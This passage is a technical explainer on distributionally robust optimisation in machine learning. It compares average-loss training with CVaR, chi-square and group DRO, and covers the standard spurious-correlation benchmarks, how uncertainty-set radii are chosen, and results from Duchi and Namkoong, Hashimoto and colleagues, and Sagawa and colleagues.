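# Distributionally robust optimisation over arbitrary sub-populations and over named groups

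## Average loss, worst-case loss and the choice of what to guard against

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do well under the worst of a chosen set of data distributions. Ordinary training aims only for good average performance, so the model can still do badly on part of the data. One motivating example in Duchi and Namkoong's *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) is speech recognition that works well overall but poorly for people with minority accents. Training for the worst case requires first choosing which cases to guard against. Researchers have mostly chosen either every sub-population above a given size, whether or not anybody can describe it, or a list of groups named in advance.

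### Loss, error and the average

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a label y. A loss is a number ℓ(θ; x, y) that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

Neural networks cannot train on the 0-1 loss directly. They learn by small steps along a gradient, and a small change in the parameters usually leaves every prediction, and so the 0-1 loss, unchanged. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the error rate. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so one confident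 mistake adds as much loss as about forty correct predictions made at 0.9. Researchers usually train on a surrogate loss but report the error rate. In *Just Train Twice*, for example, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) define the error they care about with the 0-1 loss and train with cross-entropy.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, it looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

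$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The justification for minimising average training loss is that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, so the training average is a fair estimate of the future average.

Suppose that 95% of the data belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority. Model A gets 2% of the majority and 40% of the minority wrong, so its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. Model B gets 5% of each group wrong, so its overall error rate is 5%. Model A has the lower average error despite its 40% error rate in the minority, because a percentage point of error in the majority counts nineteen times as much as one in the minority.

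Real models often end up like A because of spurious correlations, patterns that hold for most training examples and fail for the rest. If nearly all the waterbirds in a training set are pictured against water, a model can score well by detecting the water instead of the bird.

### The worst case as a game

DRO replaces the single average with a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the general problem as

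$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where "sup" can be read as "maximum" and 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, the set of possible test distributions that the training guards against. It is convenient to think of the formula as a game. The learner picks a model. An adversary then looks at that model and picks whichever distribution Q in the uncertainty set gives it the highest expected loss. The learner, knowing that this will happen, picks the model for which the adversary's best move does the least harm. The adversary is only a device for stating the problem; nobody need be attacking the model.

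In the example above, suppose the adversary can choose either group or any mixture of them. It chooses the minority against model A, which gives an error rate of 40%. The highest error rate it can force on model B is 5%, so the learner now picks B.

The uncertainty set 𝒬 determines which distributions DRO guards against. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains every distribution over the training examples, the adversary puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss, and the learner focuses on what may be a labelling error. Useful uncertainty sets lie between these extremes.

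In the versions of DRO considered here, the adversary can only reweight the training data. It multiplies the loss on each example by a non-negative weight, and the weights must average 1. Setting every weight to 1 gives ERM. The adversary can make photographs of waterbirds on land count ten times as much, but it cannot alter an image, add a new one or change a label. In adversarial training, by contrast, the adversary perturbs the inputs.

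Some forms of DRO go beyond reweighting. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, use sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Such sets can include examples that never appeared in training, which Jo and colleagues want because a few dozen examples may represent a minority group badly. However, Duchi and Namkoong point out that Wasserstein problems are computationally tractable only under restrictive conditions.

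Reweighting is the right tool for one particular kind of change, sub-population shift. Let the training distribution be a mixture of groups, with group g making up a share $p_g$ of it. Under sub-population shift the test distribution is a mixture of the same groups in different shares $q_g$, while the examples within each group look as they did before:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g p_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g P_g$$

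If the minority in the example grows from 5% to 50% of the data, model A's error rate rises from 3.9% to 21%, while model B's stays at 5%. This shift is equivalent to multiplying the weight of each minority example by 10 and the weight of each majority example by about 0.53.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, separates subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, where the test data come from somewhere new, such as a hospital that supplied no training scans. Reweighting the training data cannot represent a group that has no examples in it. Consistent with this, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 data sets and found no progress over ERM where the test data contained attributes missing from training.

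### Operations research and finance

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit Herbert Scarf with the first DRO analysis, in 1958. Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which plans for the worst single value that an uncertain quantity might take. This tends to be too cautious, because it treats a barely possible value like a likely one. DRO instead plans for the worst probability distribution the quantity might have, and takes the expected loss under that distribution.

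Research on financial risk led to the same mathematics. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues set out axioms for a "coherent" measure of risk. Under mild conditions, every measure that satisfies them equals a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. The best-known example in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst outcomes that make up a fixed share of all outcomes. An investor who minimises it is therefore solving a DRO problem.

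### Four benchmarks

Most of the measurements in this field come from four data sets. In each, researchers define groups by combining the label with an attribute that correlates with it in the training data. They report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Sagawa and colleagues built **Waterbirds** by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. The table gives the group sizes from *SAGE* (2026) and the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for an ERM model.

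| Group | Training images | Test images | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |

The test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. This makes "average accuracy" ambiguous. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set, which gives the model in the table an average of 97.3%. Weighting every test image equally gives the same model about 86%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists ERM at 84.1% on average, and this lower figure is probably due more to the method of averaging than to a weaker model.

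**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Unlike the imbalance in Waterbirds, which was designed, this one comes from the photographs themselves.

**MultiNLI** is a reading test in which the model must label the first of two sentences as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used a negation to make a contradiction, so the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two values of the attribute make six groups. The smallest group is entailment with a negation, but it was not the hardest for Liu and colleagues' ERM model, which got 80.4% of that group right and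 only 67.9% of the neutral pairs with a negation.

The task in **CivilComments**, in the version that Koh and colleagues prepared, is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. Annotators marked whether each comment mentions any of eight demographic identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups, which gives 16 groups. They split by label because a model could otherwise be equally accurate for two identities while wrongly flagging non-toxic comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The groups overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. Methods that require each example to belong to exactly one group therefore can't use these groups directly. Liu and colleagues instead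 train on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the identities, and still evaluate on the 16.

The next table gives the sizes and the results of ordinary training. The accuracies in the first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for CivilComments come from Koh and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | ERM average | ERM worst group |
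|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 16, overlapping | 520 of 133,782 test comments | 92.2% | 56.0% |

These baselines depend on the details of training. Liu and colleagues' ERM model reached 72.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, 12.6 points above the figure here, after they tuned its settings for worst-group accuracy on held-out data. A gain over ERM is therefore most informative when one team trained both models under the same rules. The benchmarks remain in use, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses three of the four.

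Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. This could happen because a model that labels more faces blond will correctly identify more of the blond men but also mislabel more dark-haired people as blond.

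### What a larger uncertainty set costs

DRO guarantees that a model's expected loss under any distribution in 𝒬 is no higher than its worst-case loss over 𝒬. Enlarging 𝒬 extends this guarantee to more distributions, but it can weaken the guarantee because it can raise, and never lower, a given model's worst-case loss. The learner also gives up accuracy elsewhere to guard against distributions that may never occur. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, average performance fell moderately. Their theory also shows that protection against large shifts can require more data for the same precision.

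The two main kinds of uncertainty set restrict the adversary's weights differently. The first caps the weight of any single example, which protects every sub-population above a given size and needs no group labels. However, it lets the adversary combine unrelated mistakes from across the data into a "sub-population" that would never occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues object to broad sets for this reason, and restrict the adversary to mixtures of named groups, so that the weights of all the examples in a group rise or fall together. The adversary can then put much more weight on a named group than a cap would allow, even all of it on a group of 56 photographs, but it cannot single out a sub-population within a group. The groups need not be demographic. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts for a language model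 by difficulty, because frequent or easy prompts can dominate the average.

The choice is how large an uncertainty set to give the adversary. A larger set protects against more shifts but can reduce accuracy on the shifts that occur. A short list of groups may avoid much of that reduction if somebody knows which groups to list and can label the training data by group.

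## The worst loss over every sub-population of a given size

Capping the weight of any single example leads to an objective called CVaR DRO, named after conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Its only parameter is the level α, the smallest share of the data that the worst-case sub-population can make up. At α = 0.1, training guards against high loss on any sub-population that makes up at least a tenth of the data, without requiring information about which one matters.

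### A cap, a tail average and a threshold

Let a model have loss $\ell_i$ on training example i, for i from 1 to N. The adversary spreads a total probability of 1 over the examples and puts $q_i$ on example i. ERM corresponds to $q_i = 1/N$ everywhere. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define CVaR DRO by capping each $q_i$ at 1/(αN):

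$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^N q_i \ell_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N},\; \sum_{i=1}^N q_i = 1 \Big\}$$

At α = 0.1, no example can count more than ten times as much as it does in ERM.

A model has losses of 0.1 (five times), 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 and 6 on ten examples, for an average of 1. With α = 0.3 the cap is 1/3, so the adversary maximises the expected loss by putting probability 1/3 on each of the three highest losses, which gives (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3. Any other choice moves probability from one of these three to an example with a lower loss. The capped maximum is therefore the average loss on the worst 30% of the examples. When αN is not a whole number, the last example to receive probability gets less than the cap. With α = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, and the adversary puts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the losses 6, 2 and 1, which gives 3.4.

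Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, train on the average of the k largest losses. With k = N this is ERM, and with k = 1 it is the maximum loss. They show that the average is a convex function of the individual losses, so gradient methods can minimise it effectively when the losses are convex in the parameters.

CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a threshold η:

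$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For the ten examples at α = 0.3, the expression in braces takes these values:

| Threshold η | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 6.00 |

The minimum is again 3. To see why the two must agree, take any probabilities q that respect the cap and any threshold η. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

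$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta) \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

The inequality drops the negative terms and raises every remaining $q_i$ to the cap, so no threshold can make the expression smaller than the value the adversary achieves. At any η between 0.3 and 1, exactly three losses lie above the threshold. The adversary puts the full cap on each of them and nothing on the rest, so the two sides are equal.

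The threshold form, known in optimisation as the dual, removes the adversary from the problem. Training minimises over the parameters and η together, and an example with a loss below η has no influence on the next step. As the model changes, different examples have losses above η.

### Why CVaR covers groups that nobody has labelled

Suppose that an unlabelled group g makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, and that $p_g$ is at least α. The data distribution P is then a mixture of the group's distribution $P_g$ and a distribution R for everybody else: $P = p_g P_g + (1 - p_g) R$. Because R is never negative, $P(x) \ge p_g P_g(x)$ for every example x. Hence

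$$\frac{P_g(x)}{P(x)} \le \frac{1}{p_g} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The ratio on the left is the weight that turns the whole data distribution into the group's. It never exceeds the cap, so the adversary could have chosen $P_g$, and the group's average loss is therefore at most $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on who belongs to the group, so the bound holds at once for all groups that are large enough, including groups that overlap.

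Duchi and Namkoong note that every distribution Q in the uncertainty set is a component of P with share α. Because Q satisfies the cap, $(P - \alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is non-negative and sums to 1, so P is a mixture of Q, with weight α, and another distribution.

This approach is useful when it is hard to list the groups. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study models that predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. They point out that a model may be least accurate at an intersection of age, race and gender, and that somebody would have to decide where one age group ends and the next begins. DRO avoids that decision because it only requires choosing α. They also note that the bound doesn't apply to a group smaller than α on its own, but does apply to any combination of that group with others that reaches α. If losses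 are never negative, the smaller group still has a weaker guarantee. At α = 0.1, for example, the average loss of a group with 4% of the data is at most 2.5 times the objective.

Covering a small group requires a very small α. The 56 photographs of waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so covering them requires capping each photograph's weight at about 86 times its ordinary value. The objective is then the average loss on the 56 photographs with the highest losses in the training set, which may be far above the average loss on waterbirds on land.

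In simple cases, CVaR DRO gives the estimate that a learner who knew the groups would have chosen. Duchi and Namkoong consider estimating a single mean, with squared loss, for several populations with different means. At α = 1 the estimate is the ordinary weighted mean. As α falls towards zero, it moves to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any population's mean. If 95% of the data centre on 0 and 5% on 10, with the same noise, the estimate moves from 0.5 to 5.

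### Chi-square DRO and the Cressie-Read family

Chi-square DRO replaces the cap with a limit on how unequal the weights are overall. Write $w_i = N q_i$ for the weight on example i, so that the weights average 1. The chi-square divergence from the original data is

$$D_{\chi^2} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w_i - 1)^2$$

which is half the variance of the weights. The adversary may use any non-negative weights for which the divergence is at most a radius ρ. Some papers leave out the factor one half, and their radii are then twice as large for the same uncertainty set.

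Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that, for small radii, the objective equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. This holds when losses are non-negative and the radius ρ is at most the variance of the loss divided by twice its squared mean. For larger radii, some examples can reach a weight of zero, and the formula becomes an upper bound.

CVaR and chi-square DRO belong to the same family. Its members, the Cressie-Read divergences, measure the average of

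$$f_k(w) = \frac{w^k - kw + k - 1}{k(k-1)}$$

over the data, and k = 2 gives $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$. Duchi and Namkoong derive a threshold form for every k above 1. With $k_* = k/(k-1)$,

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} \Big\}$$

At the best threshold, the adversary's weights are proportional to $(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*-1}$, so the choice of divergence determines how quickly weight grows with loss:

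| Objective | k | k* | Weight on an example with loss above η |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | infinite | 1 | the same for all |
| Chi-square DRO | 2 | 2 | proportional to ℓ − η |
| Cressie-Read with k = 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | proportional to (ℓ − η)² |

Lowering k makes $f_k$ less steep, so it penalises large weights less. At a fixed radius, this enlarges the uncertainty set and lets the adversary concentrate on the very highest losses. Duchi and Namkoong compared values of k in a simulation with 100 training points, in which the true boundary between two classes rotates after training. ERM had the lowest average loss when the boundary did not move. As the boundary rotated further, the order reversed, and k = 1.5, the most cautious setting they tried, did best.

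### How large the chi-square radius has to be

Users of chi-square DRO usually want to convert between the level α and the radius ρ, because only α has an obvious meaning. This requires finding the smallest ρ for which the uncertainty set contains every sub-population with a share of at least α.

The weights that produce such a sub-population lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. Therefore $w^2 \le w/\alpha$ for every example, and

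$$\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[w] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

Halving this gives a sufficient radius of (1/α − 1)/2. This is the smallest sufficient radius, because a sub-population containing exactly a share α of the examples has weights of 1/α inside and 0 outside, and these weights make the inequality an equality. At α = 0.1 this radius is 4.5.

Two other results agree with this calculation. A threshold in Duchi and Namkoong's lower bounds implies that a chi-square set of radius ρ includes every sub-population with a share of at least 1/(1 + 2ρ), which is 10% at ρ = 4.5. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) omits the factor one half, and its condition implies that a distribution confined to a share m of the data is in the set only if the radius is at least 1/m − 1.

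The radius in common use is much larger. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, prove that hidden groups lie within a radius of (1/α − 1)², or half of that in the convention used here. Zhai and colleagues list the halved version. At α = 0.1 it is 40.5, nine times the smallest radius. The excess comes from one step in the proof, which replaces (w − 1)² by its largest possible value at every example, although weights that average 1 cannot all be at their maximum. (For α above one half the squared formula gives too small a radius, but the smallest of two or more separate groups never has a share above one half.)

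A radius of 40.5 covers every sub-population with a share of at least 1/82, or 1.2%. Somebody who asks for protection at 10% and uses the common formula is in fact guarding against sub-populations about one eighth of that size. The effect on the ten examples at α = 0.3 is already visible:

| | ERM | CVaR | Chi-square, ρ = 1.17 (smallest) | Chi-square, ρ = 2.72 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on loss 6 | 10% | 33% | 53% | 78% |
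| Probability on loss 2 | 10% | 33% | 19% | 18% |
| Probability on loss 1 | 10% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| Probability on the other seven | 70% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Objective | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.70 | 5.09 |

Even the smallest radius that includes every sub-population of share α gives a higher objective than CVaR, because the resulting set also contains distributions that exceed the cap. The common radius puts most of the training weight on a single example.

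With the 0-1 loss the difference is larger still. Zhai and colleagues give closed formulas for a loss that takes two values, and at α = 0.1 these yield the following objectives:

| Model's error rate | CVaR | Chi-square, ρ = 4.5 | Chi-square, ρ = 40.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 30.8% | 90.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 50% | 70.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the common radius, a model that is wrong on 2% of examples has the same objective value as one that is wrong on all of them. Training on a surrogate loss keeps the objective from being completely flat, but the adversary still concentrates on far fewer examples than α implies.

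A second error doubles the radius again. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the factor of one half, but then use a threshold form whose constant, $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha - 1)^2 + 1}$, is for the definition with that factor. Hu and Chen repeat the constant. At α = 0.1, code that follows this formula uses a radius of 81 in the convention used here, which covers every sub-population down to 0.6% of the data. With the smallest sufficient radius, the constant would be $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 3.2 instead of 12.8. The guarantee still holds, since the larger set still contains the hidden groups, but poor results for chi-square DRO at a stated α may partly reflect a much smaller effective α.

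### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a guarantee for groups that a company cannot identify, because online services often do not know their users' demographics. They also worried that poor service to a group could get worse over time. Users may abandon a speech recogniser or keyboard that works badly for them. With less data from these users, the next model gives their group even less weight, and more of them leave.

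In their model of this loop, each group k has an expected number of users $\lambda_k$. A fraction ν of them stays after each round, and ν falls as the group's average loss $R_k$ rises. A fixed number $b_k$ of new users also arrives:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

The company then retrains on whoever is there.

When all groups are equally large and equally well served, their sizes can stay the same from round to round. Hashimoto and colleagues show that ERM may still drift away from this fixed point. In their simplest example, two groups sit at −1 and 1, the model must estimate a single number θ with squared loss, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of the users in a group with loss R stays each round. At θ = 0 both groups have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean shifts towards it, so its loss falls and the other group's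 loss rises. The imbalance then grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, in every round. With absolute loss instead, the estimate jumps to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function can make the balanced state stable.

Their argument for DRO is by induction over rounds. Suppose every group's share of both current users and new arrivals is above α. If each group's loss stays below a certain ceiling, which depends on the retention function, enough users stay to keep every group's share above α in the next round. The DRO objective is an upper bound on each group's loss, so it is enough to keep the objective below the ceiling in each round. The argument doesn't require a fair fixed point to exist, but it does require a model good enough to keep the objective below the ceiling, which Hashimoto and colleagues concede is hard to check in practice.

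They first tested the idea on simulated data, with two equally large groups and a linear classifier. The best classifier for either group is only 50% accurate on the other, but a compromise classifier does well on both. Under ERM, one group shrank and accuracy on it fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Chi-square DRO, set for α = 0.2, kept accuracy on the minority at about 80%. When the researchers shrank the minority to 1% of the data, DRO still classified 75% of it correctly.

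In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues had people use autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and what they call Standard-American English. They trained ten systems, one with ERM and one with DRO for each of five mixtures of the dialects. Each worker, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, retyped ten tweets from one dialect using one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them in the equation above to simulate the feedback loop. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority.

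These results are encouraging, but the loop was simulated, and the workers were retyping a dialect they may not have spoken. Their comments also suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, so part of the gain may have come from a mismatch between the training loss and what users wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the "minority" that DRO finds may not match a group with a history of discrimination. They also warn that outliers can easily look like a badly served minority.

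### The cost in data

A worst-case objective is hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases adds 0.0001 to the error rate. By Zhai and colleagues' formulas, it adds 0.001 to CVaR at α = 0.1, about 0.03 to the chi-square objective at ρ = 4.5, and about 0.09 at ρ = 40.5. Yet a sample of 10,000 examples will contain no such mistake 37% of the time.

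Duchi and Namkoong turn this into a general result. They compare the worst-case loss of the model trained on n examples with the lowest that any model in the class could reach. For bounded losses, and leaving logarithmic factors aside, the gap shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$$

For chi-square DRO, where $k_* = 2$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. At k = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and at k = 1.25, 32 times. They also prove lower bounds that match these rates, so no other method could do better on every problem.

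The radius also affects the error bound, even where it doesn't change the convergence rate. In Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound for chi-square DRO, the estimation error is proportional to 1 + 2ρ. At α = 0.1, moving from the smallest radius to the commonly used one multiplies the bound by 8.2, and offsetting that increase would take about 67 times as much data. Actual errors may grow less than the bound does.

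For a single fixed distribution, however, the error in the parameters shrinks at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for every k above 1, under smoothness conditions and if the best parameters are unique. The error also follows a normal distribution in the limit, so statisticians can compute confidence intervals. The slow rates apply to the hardest distributions, which a given application may not resemble.

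### Typed digits, crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong's clearest experiment mixes handwritten and typed digits. They started from MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and replaced between 0 and 600 of the roughly 6,000 images of each digit with typed ones. The training data had no labels showing which images were typed. They fitted a linear classifier on features from a small neural network, using ERM and chi-square DRO with several radii. The table gives the error rates on typed test digits for ERM and for DRO with ρ = 50.

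| Typed share of training data | All typed digits: ERM | All typed digits: DRO | Typed 9s: ERM | Typed 9s: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 0.17% | 11.05% | 9.48% | 19.00% | 10.83% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 1.67% | 5.07% | 3.82% | 9.35% | 4.13% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

DRO reduced the overall error on typed digits at every mixture, usually by one or two percentage points. On handwritten digits, it raised the error by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points, from a rate below 1%. The gains were largest for hard digits such as 9. But with no typed digits in training, DRO raised the error on typed 6s from 35.63% to 38.39%.

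By the calculation above, a radius of 50 covers sub-populations with a share of at least 1/101, so the guarantee covers the typed digits only when they make up at least about 1% of the data. DRO also helped at 0.1%, presumably because the typed digits were hard in the same way as some handwritten ones, so putting extra weight on hard examples helped with both. Adding typed digits helped far more than DRO did. Raising their share from 0.1% to 1% halved ERM's error, while switching to DRO at 0.1% reduced it by about a seventh.

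In a second experiment, linear models predicted the rate of violent crime in a community from 122 attributes. Duchi and Namkoong split 2,118 communities at random 50 times, each time using 1,800 for training. Compared with standard forms of regularisation, which restrict the size of the parameters, DRO gave a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error. Increasing the radius raised the median error slowly and lowered the maximum error, as the theory predicts.

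In their third experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained models to identify a dog's breed from among 120, with 100 training images of each, and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the model's five best guesses. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% under ERM to 17% under DRO. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, which is unexpected for a method that gives up average performance to protect the worst case. They suspect that DRO also acted as a regulariser and reduced overfitting, so it is difficult to say how much of the gain on hard breeds came from guarding against the worst case.

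They say the most important limitation of their approach is the lack of guidance on choosing the divergence and the radius. One remedy they propose is to sort the training examples by the value to be predicted, split them into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and keep the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. Another is to tune on a small data set from a population known to do worse than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, they tuned on 100 examples from a moderately unusual population, and the resulting model did well on a much rarer one that never appeared in training. Both remedies use a little of the group information that the method was meant to do without.

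## The worst loss over named groups

Group DRO takes away the adversary's choice of individual examples. Somebody divides the data into m groups before training, and the adversary decides only how much each group counts. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group g, the uncertainty set that Sagawa and colleagues use contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

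Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on group g. Its expected loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number when all the weight is there. In geometric terms, the possible weights form a simplex (a triangle when there are three groups), and a linear function on a simplex peaks at a corner. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and the objective becomes

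$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

A model with a loss of at most 0.5 on each group therefore has a loss of at most 0.5 on any mixture of the groups. The objective does not include the groups' shares of the training data. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model predicts without one.

### What each adversary can do

With N training examples, the adversary in CVaR DRO chooses N − 1 weights, subject to the cap, and these determine the last one because all the weights must sum to 1. With m groups, the adversary in group DRO chooses m − 1 weights. For Waterbirds, this means 4,794 weights in CVaR DRO and 3 in group DRO.

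In exchange, the group DRO adversary can choose distributions much further from the training data. Sagawa and colleagues describe this set of distributions as having a "wider radius but with fewer degrees of freedom". Putting all the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land gives a chi-square divergence of 42.3, whereas a radius of 4.5 covers every sub-population that makes up a tenth of the data.

The ten examples used earlier, with losses of 0.1 (five times), 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 and 6, illustrate both differences. At α = 0.3 their CVaR is 3. If one group contains the losses 0.1, 1 and 2 and the other contains the remaining seven, the group averages are 1.03 and 0.99, so the group DRO objective is only 1.03. The adversary cannot put weight on the loss of 6 without putting the same weight on each of the six easy examples in its group. If the example with a loss of 6 is instead a group by itself, the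 group DRO objective rises to 6, twice the CVaR, because group DRO does not have CVaR's cap, which limits the weight on any one example to a third.

Neither uncertainty set always contains the other. If every group has a share of at least α, the CVaR set contains each group, and therefore every mixture of them, so the group DRO objective is at most $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. A group with a share below α exceeds the cap and falls outside the CVaR set. The CVaR set usually contains distributions that give some members of a group more weight than others, which no mixture of whole groups can do.

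*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) covers both objectives with one formula, which caps the group weights $q_g$. The problem is group DRO when the cap has no effect, and CVaR DRO when there is a cap and each example is its own group.

### The online algorithm

The simplest way to train on a maximum is to find the group with the highest average loss at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this type unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm changes the group weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

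1. Draw a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example, and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

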